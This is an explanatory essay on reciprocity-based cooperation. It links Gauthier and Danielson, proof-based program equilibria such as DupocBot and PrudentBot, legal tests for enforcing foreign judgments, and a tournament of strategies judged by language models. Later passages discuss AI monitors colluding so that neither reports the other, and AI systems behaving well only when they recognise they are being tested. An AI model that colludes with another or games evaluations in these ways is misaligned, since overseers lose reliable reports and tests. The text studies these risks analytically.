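# Cooperation between AI systems conditioned on reciprocity, and what legal reciprocity tests show about it

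## Cooperating only with those who would reciprocate

A reciprocity condition is a rule to cooperate with a counterpart only if that counterpart would cooperate in return. Researchers have begun to build such rules into AI agents, and courts and legislatures have applied them to foreign countries for more than a century. The rule is harder to apply than to state, because it depends on what the counterpart would do in a situation that may never have come up.

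Suppose two AI agents work for competing companies that buy from the same supplier. Each has spent money finding out which of the supplier's parts fail early, and each could save the other a lot of trouble by sharing its results. But sharing would also help a competitor, so the first agent's owner tells it to share if the other agent would do the same.

Suppose a foreign court has ordered a debtor to pay, the debtor's money is in a local bank, and the creditor asks a local court to order payment without hearing the dispute again. Local law allows this only if the foreign country would do the same for local judgments. The judge therefore has to work out what the foreign court would do if the case ran in the opposite direction. Similarly, the agent has to work out what the other agent would do if their roles were reversed.

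### Why both sides refuse by default

Both situations resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game itself to experiments at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, gives it these payoffs, where a higher number is better and the row player's score comes first:

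| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting is better by one point either way, so game theorists say that it dominates. The column player faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 2 if both had cooperated.

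A player that reasons this way needs to know only its own payoffs. It has no use for a reciprocity test, because nothing it learned about the counterpart would change its move. A player that does test has already stopped choosing the better reply to whatever the other side does.

AI agents could face the same structure in ordinary business. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to give away, and imagine AI systems running them. Both funds value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units per dollar and does not care about the other town. If both clean their own streets, each fund values the result at 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each values the result at 40,000, because it also values the other's donation. If one cleans its streets while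 the other gives to the climate, the first values the result at 50,000 and the second at 20,000.

Unlike these funds, courts take turns. One country honours a judgment and finds out years later whether the other will do the same. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever gets help first then has no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that taking turns does not remove the dilemma, because the first player can foresee that the second will defect and so defects as well.

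### Three ways to cooperate

The simplest policy is to cooperate always. It scores 2 against other cooperators and 0 against anyone who notices.

A second policy is to reciprocate past conduct. Its best-known form is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of computer programs playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit for tat won both. Philipps explains why by comparing it with a program that always defects. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each, while two defectors earn 10 each. When tit for tat plays a defector, it loses the first round and then defects too, so it finishes only slightly behind, with 9 points to the defector's 12.

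Tit for tat depends on the players interacting repeatedly. Some games happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. Even in a long series, a purely self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a round it knows is the last. A player using tit for tat also has to start by trusting a new counterpart, because it has no past behavior to respond to.

The third policy, and the one a reciprocity condition expresses, is to cooperate with those who are disposed to reciprocate. It depends on what the counterpart would do, and past conduct is only one kind of evidence about that. A stranger with no record can qualify if there is some other way to judge its intentions, and a spotless record may not be enough if the counterpart has behaved well only for fear of retaliation.

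### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the third policy its standard form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He wanted to show that people who care only about their own interests still have reason to keep agreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* summarises his argument that people who adopt a disposition to act morally towards others who share it win each other's trust and can then cooperate.

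Gauthier called such a person a constrained maximizer. She follows a joint plan under two conditions. The plan must be fair and, if everyone follows it, leave her better off than if everyone pursued their own interest separately. She must also expect to be better off in that way given what she believes about the others, which protects her from exploitation. With the payoffs above, separate self-interest gives her 1. If she thinks the counterpart will cooperate with probability x, cooperating gives her 2x on average, so she cooperates when x is more than one half. This threshold depends on the payoffs. If being the only one to cooperate gave her −8 instead of 0, she would need to be more than 90% sure that the counterpart would cooperate.

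Unlike a shrewd egoist, the constrained maximizer cooperates even when the other player is certain to cooperate and defecting would bring her 3. She does so because others have reason to avoid anyone who would take the 3. In 2013 Gauthier changed his account of why this is rational, replacing the constrained maximizer with "rational cooperators", who look for an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The constrained maximizer is the relevant figure here because her policy depends on reading other people.

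### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), turned these ideas into computer programs and entered them in tournaments where they could read one another's strategies before moving. He thought Gauthier's policy was too generous because a constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with her, even someone who cooperates with everybody. Danielson asked why she should pass up the 3 points she could get by defecting against such a player, who would never punish her for it. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only with a player who would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected.

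If every player can read every other perfectly, the row player scores as follows:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last two rows differ only in the first column. Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants: the constrained maximizer always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only to buyers who haggle. Gauthier replied that Danielson had made a "moral monster". Danielson's defence was that defectors live off people who cooperate unconditionally, so a society that supports unconditional cooperators indirectly supports defectors. Philipps finds this persuasive only while the examples are abstract, because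 with real people in the roles, the advice becomes to get rid of the weak so that the wicked have nobody to prey on.

Most reciprocity conditions in law match Gauthier's position here. A country that enforces foreign judgments without asking for anything in return passes the usual test, which requires only that it would enforce. The condition therefore gives no country a reason to drop an unconditional policy or to adopt a conditional one. Danielson's rule would punish the generous country until it demanded something in return.

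Policies that depend on each other can be circular. If each of two players resolves to do whatever the other does, both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with their policies, which don't determine which outcome occurs. If one resolves to copy the other and the other resolves to do the opposite, no pair of moves is consistent with both policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that programs built this way may run forever without choosing a move, and that it is not obvious that the rules of Gauthier and Danielson, as stated, let a player cooperate even with its own twin. Danielson had to write approximations that could. Later work starts from this difficulty and studies program equilibrium, a pair of programs, each able to read the other, such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

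### Faked dispositions

An obvious objection to the third policy is that players can fake their disposition. Under the payoffs above, a player does best by defecting while looking like a constrained maximizer, because it then collects 3 from every honest player.

Gauthier answered that people are neither transparent nor opaque. They are translucent: others can judge their dispositions imperfectly, but better than by guessing. He argued that this can be enough, and the arithmetic is worth following. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in a population in which everyone else is a disguised defector. Two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other with probability p and score 2 each; if recognition fails, both defect and score 1. When a constrained maximizer meets a defector, the disguise works with probability q, and the scores are 0 and 3. Otherwise both score 1. On average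 the constrained maximizer earns 1 + rp − (1 − r)q and the defector earns 1 + 2rq. Honesty pays better only if

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

When half the population is honest, recognition has to succeed more than three times as often as disguise. If disguises work one time in ten, honest players need to recognise each other in just over three meetings out of ten. But if only a tenth of the population is honest, recognition has to succeed more than 11 times as often as disguise, so with the same disguises even perfect recognition would not be enough.

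Gauthier's reply shows that the policy can survive some deception. Whether it does depends on how well players can detect fakers and how many honest players there are to meet. Gauthier added that constrained maximizers have every reason to get better at detection, though fakers have just as much reason to improve their disguises. Each player also needs some assurance that the other can detect honesty, because recognising an honest counterpart is of little use to a player who doubts that the counterpart has recognised her.

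Applying the formula can lead to two kinds of mistake. A false rejection is refusing to cooperate with a counterpart that would have reciprocated, and a false acceptance is cooperating with one that does not. How often each occurs depends partly on legibility, meaning how easily others can tell from the available evidence what a counterpart would do. Humans are not very legible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more so, because they often have to deliberate in public before they act. Software can be more legible still if its code is published. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the charitable funds might run open-source systems because donors demand it.

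### Recognition, comity and the burden of proof

Recognition of a judgment is a court's acceptance of a foreign court's decision without retrying the case. Enforcement comes next, when officials take the money from the debtor's bank account or wages. Courts refuse recognition for many reasons unrelated to reciprocity, such as the foreign court's lack of authority over the defendant or the winner's use of fraud to obtain the judgment. A reciprocity condition is an additional requirement, and it matters only where no higher rule settles the question. The US Constitution obliges American states to honour one another's judgments, so a judge in Ohio does not ask how Texas treats judgments from Ohio.

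Comity is the courtesy that courts extend to one another. Dutch jurists developed the idea in the late seventeenth century to explain why one sovereign would give effect to another's law. In Hilton v. Guyot (1895), the US Supreme Court placed comity between absolute obligation and mere goodwill. That leaves room for a reciprocity condition, since a court under an absolute duty could not ask for anything in return and one acting from pure goodwill would not want to. English courts instead enforce foreign judgments because the debtor is obliged to pay what the foreign court ordered, so it hardly matters how the foreign country treats English judgments.

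The party that bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. In ordinary civil cases in common-law countries, that party must show that its version is more likely than not, which is also the constrained maximizer's threshold with the payoffs above. Often there is little evidence to weigh. If no foreign court has ever been asked to enforce a local judgment, whichever party bears the burden may lose, whether that is a creditor who must prove reciprocity or a debtor who must disprove it. An AI agent also needs a rule for missing evidence, even if its designers never thought of it as a burden of proof. If it refuses to cooperate whenever it cannot tell whether its counterpart would reciprocate, it places the burden on the counterpart.

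### Five questions

The AI systems and the laws in the following sections differ in almost every detail, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. What must the counterpart reciprocate? It could be the identical act, or merely something comparable. A country might enforce foreign commercial debts and refuse foreign libel awards.
2. What evidence counts? A court might accept the text of a foreign statute or insist on an actual case. An agent might read its counterpart's code, or look only at its record.
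3. Who bears the burden of proof?
4. What is the default? This is what the deciding party does when the evidence neither proves nor disproves reciprocity.
5. Who pays for a mistake? In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who wrongly trusts a defector bears the loss itself. In court, a false rejection falls on a creditor who has no control over how the judges in the creditor's own country treat foreigners.

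## Programs that cooperate only after proving the other will

If a counterpart can read an AI agent's source code, it has better evidence than a track record, because the code determines what the agent will do even in situations that have never come up. Game theorists study this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. The hard part is deciding what a program should look for in that code.

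### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two programmers who share a computer. Each submits a program that decides whether to open its owner's disk space to the public. Both programmers would rather have both disks open than both closed, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open.

A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's solution uses both facts in a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, the texts match, so both cooperate and get 2 under the payoffs used so far. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and the players cooperate even though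 they play the game only once.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently and that gives each player at least its guaranteed payoff. A player's guaranteed payoff is the amount that the others cannot push it below. The programs carry out the agreed plan if all the texts match and punish whoever submitted a different one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the guaranteed payoff is 1, so the theorem covers very unequal outcomes. One player could cooperate every time and the other only half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a program that always defects is a best reply to another one.

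A program that decides whether to cooperate by comparing texts rejects nearly every other program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two copies that defect against each other after a comment is added to one, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, but it wrongly rejects every honest program that someone else wrote.

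### Looking for a proof

A better program would examine what the counterpart's code does and ignore how its author wrote it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe one that defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call it DupocBot. In outline it runs like this:

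```
DupocBot(k), given the counterpart's source code:
    search every proof of length k or less for a proof that
        "the counterpart cooperates with DupocBot(k)"
    if there is one:  cooperate
    otherwise:        defect
```

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can describe programs because a number can encode any string of symbols, including a program. If the system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first need a proof that the defector will cooperate, which is false.

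Whether DupocBot can find a proof of cooperation depends on k, the limit on the proof's length. Critch and colleagues give the example of DefectBot, which always defects. A hardworking undergraduate could write out a full proof that it defects, but not in ten characters. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample. The same is true of a proof that CooperateBot, which always cooperates, will cooperate. DupocBot therefore defects even against CooperateBot when k is very small.

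The outcome is much less obvious when two DupocBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the proof seems to have to contain a proof that contains another proof, and so on forever. If so, no finite search would find it, and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and around 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

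They cooperate, provided k is large enough. This follows from a theorem in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. If □P means "there is a proof of P", Löb's theorem states that whenever the system can prove □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P is true"), it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because □P → P means only that the system's proofs of P can be trusted.

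Let P be the statement "both DupocBots cooperate". Leaving aside the length limit, the argument goes as follows.

1. If there is a proof of P, each program finds it and cooperates, which makes P true. The system can verify this from the code, so it proves □P → P.
2. Write a sentence S that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of S, then P." Logicians have known how to build such sentences since Gödel.
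3. Suppose there is a proof of S. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof of P.
4. By step 1, a proof of P makes P true. So if there is a proof of S, then P.
5. That is exactly what S states, so steps 3 and 4 have proved S.
6. Since S has a proof, step 4 gives P, and both programs cooperate.

The argument is finite, so a long enough search finds a proof. It avoids an endless regress because S refers to itself directly instead of containing a chain of proofs about proofs. The argument doesn't work for defection because only a proof of cooperation changes what a DupocBot does, so mutual defection never becomes self-fulfilling.

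Unlike CliqueBot, these programs do not need matching source code to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues studied a version with no limit on proof length, called FairBot, and showed that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems, as long as the proof systems have enough in common. But the other program's code must still be legible. Critch and colleagues point out that DupocBot will not cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled for its proof search to analyze, even if that program would have cooperated.

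DupocBot looks for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate. A reciprocity test is slightly different because it concerns what the counterpart would do in return. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the counterpart will cooperate". Two such programs cooperate with each other, again by Löb's theorem, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. They also cooperate with DupocBot.

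Critch and colleagues think institutions could use the same reasoning. Suppose two organisations each have a firm policy of cooperating once they know the other will. They inspect each other's rules and staff, attach the records to a document predicting that both will cooperate, and sign it. The prediction is circular, but given those policies it is self-fulfilling, with no contract to enforce it. Courts that wait for a precedent from the other country cannot do this, because they require an actual case.

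### Refusing unconditional cooperators

DupocBot and FairBot both cooperate with CooperateBot, as Gauthier's constrained maximizer would. Barasz and colleagues agree with Danielson that this is a waste, since defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't, so it is formally a player that always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

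The example is persuasive partly because nobody cares what happens to a virus, and it would be less comfortable if a generous person took the virus's place. Still, it shows that a program needs some way to tell a reciprocator from something that happens to be harmless.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the counterpart cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. This lets it cooperate with FairBot and refuse CooperateBot, which fails the second check. That check is essential because Barasz and colleagues proved that, among programs that decide by proofs about behaviour, one that looks only at how the counterpart treats it cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot, since both provably cooperate with it.

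The second check also needs a stronger proof system. Suppose the counterpart is FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. But Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction.

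Barasz and colleagues therefore run the second check in PA+1, which is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It is easy to prove in PA+1 that both FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both checks, it would not cooperate with itself.

### Who bears the burden of proof

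DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector. CupodBot does the reverse, cooperating unless it finds a proof of defection, which is the programming equivalent of presumed reciprocity. It therefore never defects against a cooperator.

Two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. Löb's theorem guarantees that a self-fulfilling proof of mutual defection exists, and the bots cooperate only when k is too small for them to find it. Critch and colleagues warn that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't know each other well should switch to a policy like DupocBot's before becoming more transparent to each other. This is not an argument against presumptions in court, because judges do not search for self-fulfilling proofs.

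Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, but they conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument is not a proof, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. A proof about cooperation might have no equally short counterpart about defection.

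Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2026 by building a proof system in which the exchange always works. The system has one symbol for each action. An axiom states that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which, and nothing else in the system distinguishes them. So swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length.

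1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it.
2. Swap the two actions in that statement. "Cooperates" becomes "defects", and since swapping the actions turns each program into the other, the programs trade places too. The new statement is that DupocBot defects against CupodBot.
3. This is exactly what CupodBot tries to prove. The two searches have the same limit, so they both succeed or both fail.
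4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false.
5. So both searches fail, and each program falls back on its default. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This is true for every k, so giving both programs more time to search would not change it. The proof is computer-checked, as are the other results in the paper. With a large enough k, the two programs compare as follows:

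| Counterpart | DupocBot's result | CupodBot's result |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| DefectBot | Both defect | Both defect |
| DupocBot | Both cooperate | CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot defects |
| CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | Both defect |

Where the burden of proof falls makes no difference against programs that ignore their counterpart, but it matters when both programs are trying to predict each other. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, neither finds a proof, so DupocBot defects by default and CupodBot cooperates by default. DupocBot has falsely rejected a cooperator and earns 3, while CupodBot has falsely accepted a defector and earns 0.

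### When the evidence is a failed search

Some honest programs are hard to verify even when their code is clear. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its counterpart is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. When it meets DupocBot, the search fails, so it cooperates. But to verify that the program will cooperate, DupocBot has to prove, within length k, that a search of length k fails.

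There is no general way to prove that a proof search fails while staying within that search's own limit. A program could search for a proof that it will defect, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and its search would have found it. This contradicts the search's failure, so some failed searches have no proof of failure within their own limit.

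How much longer is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues say this depends on the length of the shortest proof that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. That length must grow at least as fast as some small power of n, but logicians don't know whether about n symbols could be enough. For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assume that these proofs don't fit within the limit, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

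PrudentBot's second check requires proving that a search failed. When proofs have a length limit, PrudentBot can't switch to a stronger proof system for this check, only to a larger limit. Duclaux and colleagues built a version that uses the same limit for both checks. Two copies of this version cooperate with each other if the proofs of failure fit within the limit, and defect if they don't.

DupocBot is also slow. Critch and colleagues define it to search every possible text in alphabetical order, which takes exponentially longer as proofs get longer. They note that it could stop almost at once if it tried the right proof first, and they conjecture that an ordinary computer could then run two DupocBots until both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues consider the searches impractical, so they proved what each program would do instead of running them.

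### Simulation and similarity

Instead of proving what its counterpart will do, a program can run the counterpart's code. If both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and they never stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise run the counterpart's code against its own and copy the counterpart's move. If that probability is one in ten, two such programs go through about ten nested runs on average before one cooperates outright, and each run above it then copies that cooperation. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies. The drawback is that the program cooperates with a defector one time in ten. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out the advantage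 that it works on a large neural network, about which it may be impossible to prove anything. With three players the method fails, because each run starts nearly two more and the number of runs grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate when they stop. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. The players can use different methods and still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other.

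A program could also manage with much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each player sees only a number that measures how different the two programs are, and its policy sets how likely it is to cooperate at each value. Unlike CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, such a policy can tolerate small differences. Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on what the number measures. If the number is the same whatever the players submit, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

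### How much a program needs to know

Most agents will have only partial information about each other. They may be able to query a model without seeing inside it, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information cooperation needs, using eight simple programs. Four were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four decided what to do by running the counterpart against test programs. One, for example, treated the counterpart as the counterpart would treat CooperateBot. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector.

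Duclaux and colleagues began with full information. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least one in nine, and no other program is required in all of these equilibria. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. CooperateBot usually survived too. Danielson had feared that tolerating unconditional cooperators, as DupocBot does, would let defectors take over, but this did not happen in the simulations.

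Next they withheld the source code and gave each program a belief instead, meaning a probability for each of the eight programs its counterpart might be. Programs similar to the real counterpart got higher probabilities. In the behavioural version, two programs counted as similar if they acted alike against most of the eight. In the syntactic version, they counted as similar if their code had a similar structure.

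The experiment had two settings, transparency and caution. Transparency is the share of a program's uncertainty about its counterpart's identity that the information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Caution is how sure a program must be before it cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if it sees at least an 80% chance that its counterpart is a program it would cooperate with if it knew the counterpart's identity. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

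| Caution | Behavioural | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. In the behavioural version with caution at 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of the behavioural version where they cycled without settling. Programs that require certainty cooperate only when the other party's identity is fully known.

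Some of this abruptness comes from the design, because all the programs have the same caution level and each switches from defecting to cooperating as soon as its belief crosses that level. A population with varied caution levels would probably change more gradually. The caution level is also a design choice. With these payoffs, Gauthier's reasoning would favour cooperating whenever the counterpart is more than one-third likely to cooperate, so every level in the table is stricter than a self-interested program needs.

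The exact numbers shouldn't be taken as estimates for real AI systems, because they come from a toy library of eight programs, each a few lines long, and depend on which programs it contains. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs under full information, one of which defects only against DupocBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. The open question about proof length matters more. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but the single thresholds disappear. At the higher caution levels, cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency and then vanishes before it returns.

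Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds as a way to prevent some kinds of cooperation. If a company uses one AI system to report another's misconduct, cooperation between the two means that neither reports the other. To prevent this, a designer could try to keep the information each system has about the other below the threshold.

### Changes that nobody can detect

More information about a counterpart's program does not help if it doesn't show how the program will act. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the counterpart but takes whatever action the player wants. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, and neither chooses its program at random, the only program equilibrium outcomes are the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. Both players therefore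 defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose both programs cooperate in equilibrium. One player could replace its program with an indistinguishable one that defects. The counterpart would receive the same information, so it would still cooperate, and the player who switched would earn 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation therefore can't be an equilibrium. This is the worst case of Gauthier's problem of faked dispositions, because the counterpart can never detect the fake.

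In black-box testing, a tester gives a system some inputs and observes what it does without seeing its code. A system that behaves well on every input in the test but defects on all others will produce the same results as one that behaves well on every input. Passing such a test is therefore evidence of reciprocity only if the system cannot distinguish the test from the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI models to recognise when someone is testing them.

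The programs of Cooper and colleagues are designed to meet this condition with one another. Each one runs the others with the first few shared random numbers removed, and the remaining numbers look like any other random sequence. A program's input therefore doesn't show whether it is making the real decision or being simulated by another program, so it cannot cooperate only when it is being simulated.

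## Language models that read each other's strategies

A language model can read a counterpart's code, or a plain description of its policy, and predict what the counterpart would do without proving it. It can do this even when the code has added comments or renamed variables, or when the counterpart is too complicated for a proof search. But its prediction can be wrong, and two models may interpret the same text differently.

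### A tournament of written strategies

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) ran a tournament between nine strategies written in ordinary English. In each round, one strategy, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally with the other strategy, the recipient, or takes all of it. The recipient has no move. Every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and also plays a copy of itself, which makes 81 decisions.

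Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, made all of the decisions. For each one, it received the rules, both strategy texts, and an instruction to apply the dictator's strategy. Glass used strategies written in prose because programs had been bad at analysing other programs. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

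A player who receives an amount v gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so extra money matters less to a player who already has some. Sharing gives each player ln 31, or 3.434. Taking gives the dictator ln 61, or 4.111, and the recipient nothing. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.677 and raises the recipient's by 3.434. The recipient's gain is 5.07 times the dictator's loss, so receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

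Two strategies that meet once in each role play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, it gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. The gain from defecting is small compared with the gain from mutual cooperation, so Gauthier's constrained maximizer would share with anyone who was more than 20% likely to share in return. With the payoffs used earlier, the threshold was 50%.

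The table counts each strategy's round against itself.

| Strategy | Shares with | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who refuse to share with non-cooperators | 3 | 7 | 59.005 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | 5 | 7 | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | Anyone who follows a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.298 |
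| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient in a non-trivial way | 7 | 6 | 52.864 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.432 |

Each score is nine times 4.111, minus 0.677 for every share given, plus 3.434 for every share received. Selfish kept every endowment it controlled and still came last, because only Generous shared with it. Mirror, a pure reciprocity condition, gave and received eight shares and came first.

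Glass then kept the decisions fixed and varied the payoffs, using a model of a population in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. The result depends on the ratio between what half the endowment is worth to a player and what all of it is worth. This ratio was 0.835 in the tournament. When it is below 0.5, two players who share with each other do worse than two who take, and Selfish dominates the population. At 0.51, Selfish is down to 9%, and by 0.55 it has almost disappeared.

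A player with diminishing returns always values half the endowment at more than half the value of the whole. But a company that values every dollar equally values half the endowment at exactly 0.5 of the whole, so sharing creates no surplus. It would need another reason to cooperate, for example that sharing its test results helps the other side more than it hurts the company.

### What it costs to be misread

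In this game, a strategy's legibility depends on how clear its text is to a language model. When a dictator mistakes a cooperative recipient for a selfish one, the recipient loses 3.43 and the dictator gains 0.68 in that round. The recipient bears the loss from the dictator's mistake, much as a creditor does when a foreign court wrongly refuses its judgment. A dictator that mistakes a selfish recipient for a cooperative one loses only 0.68.

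An author can therefore gain more by writing a clear strategy than by reading other strategies carefully. American states had a similar reason to put their practice on foreign judgments into statutes that foreign courts could read.

To test how much the results depended on which model read the strategies, Glass had two other models repeat the decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original in 79 of 81 cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements covered five cases, all borderline, such as whether Intelligence follows a norm of reciprocity. Agreement between models is the only available check, because a strategy's behaviour depends entirely on how a model interprets its text. Agreement is also easier to reach because the nine texts total only about 500 words.

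Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, rather than the model's judgment, caused one kind of misreading. The filter blocked eight rounds, all involving Chivalry's harmless text, so an older model decided them instead. An agent without a substitute reader would have had to use its default.

### Two consistent answers

When Mirror meets another Mirror, its rule is circular, because the rule is consistent with both of them sharing and with both of them taking. Proof-based programs resolve this circularity through Löb's theorem. Mirror's text contains nothing equivalent, so the model that reads it has to pick an answer.

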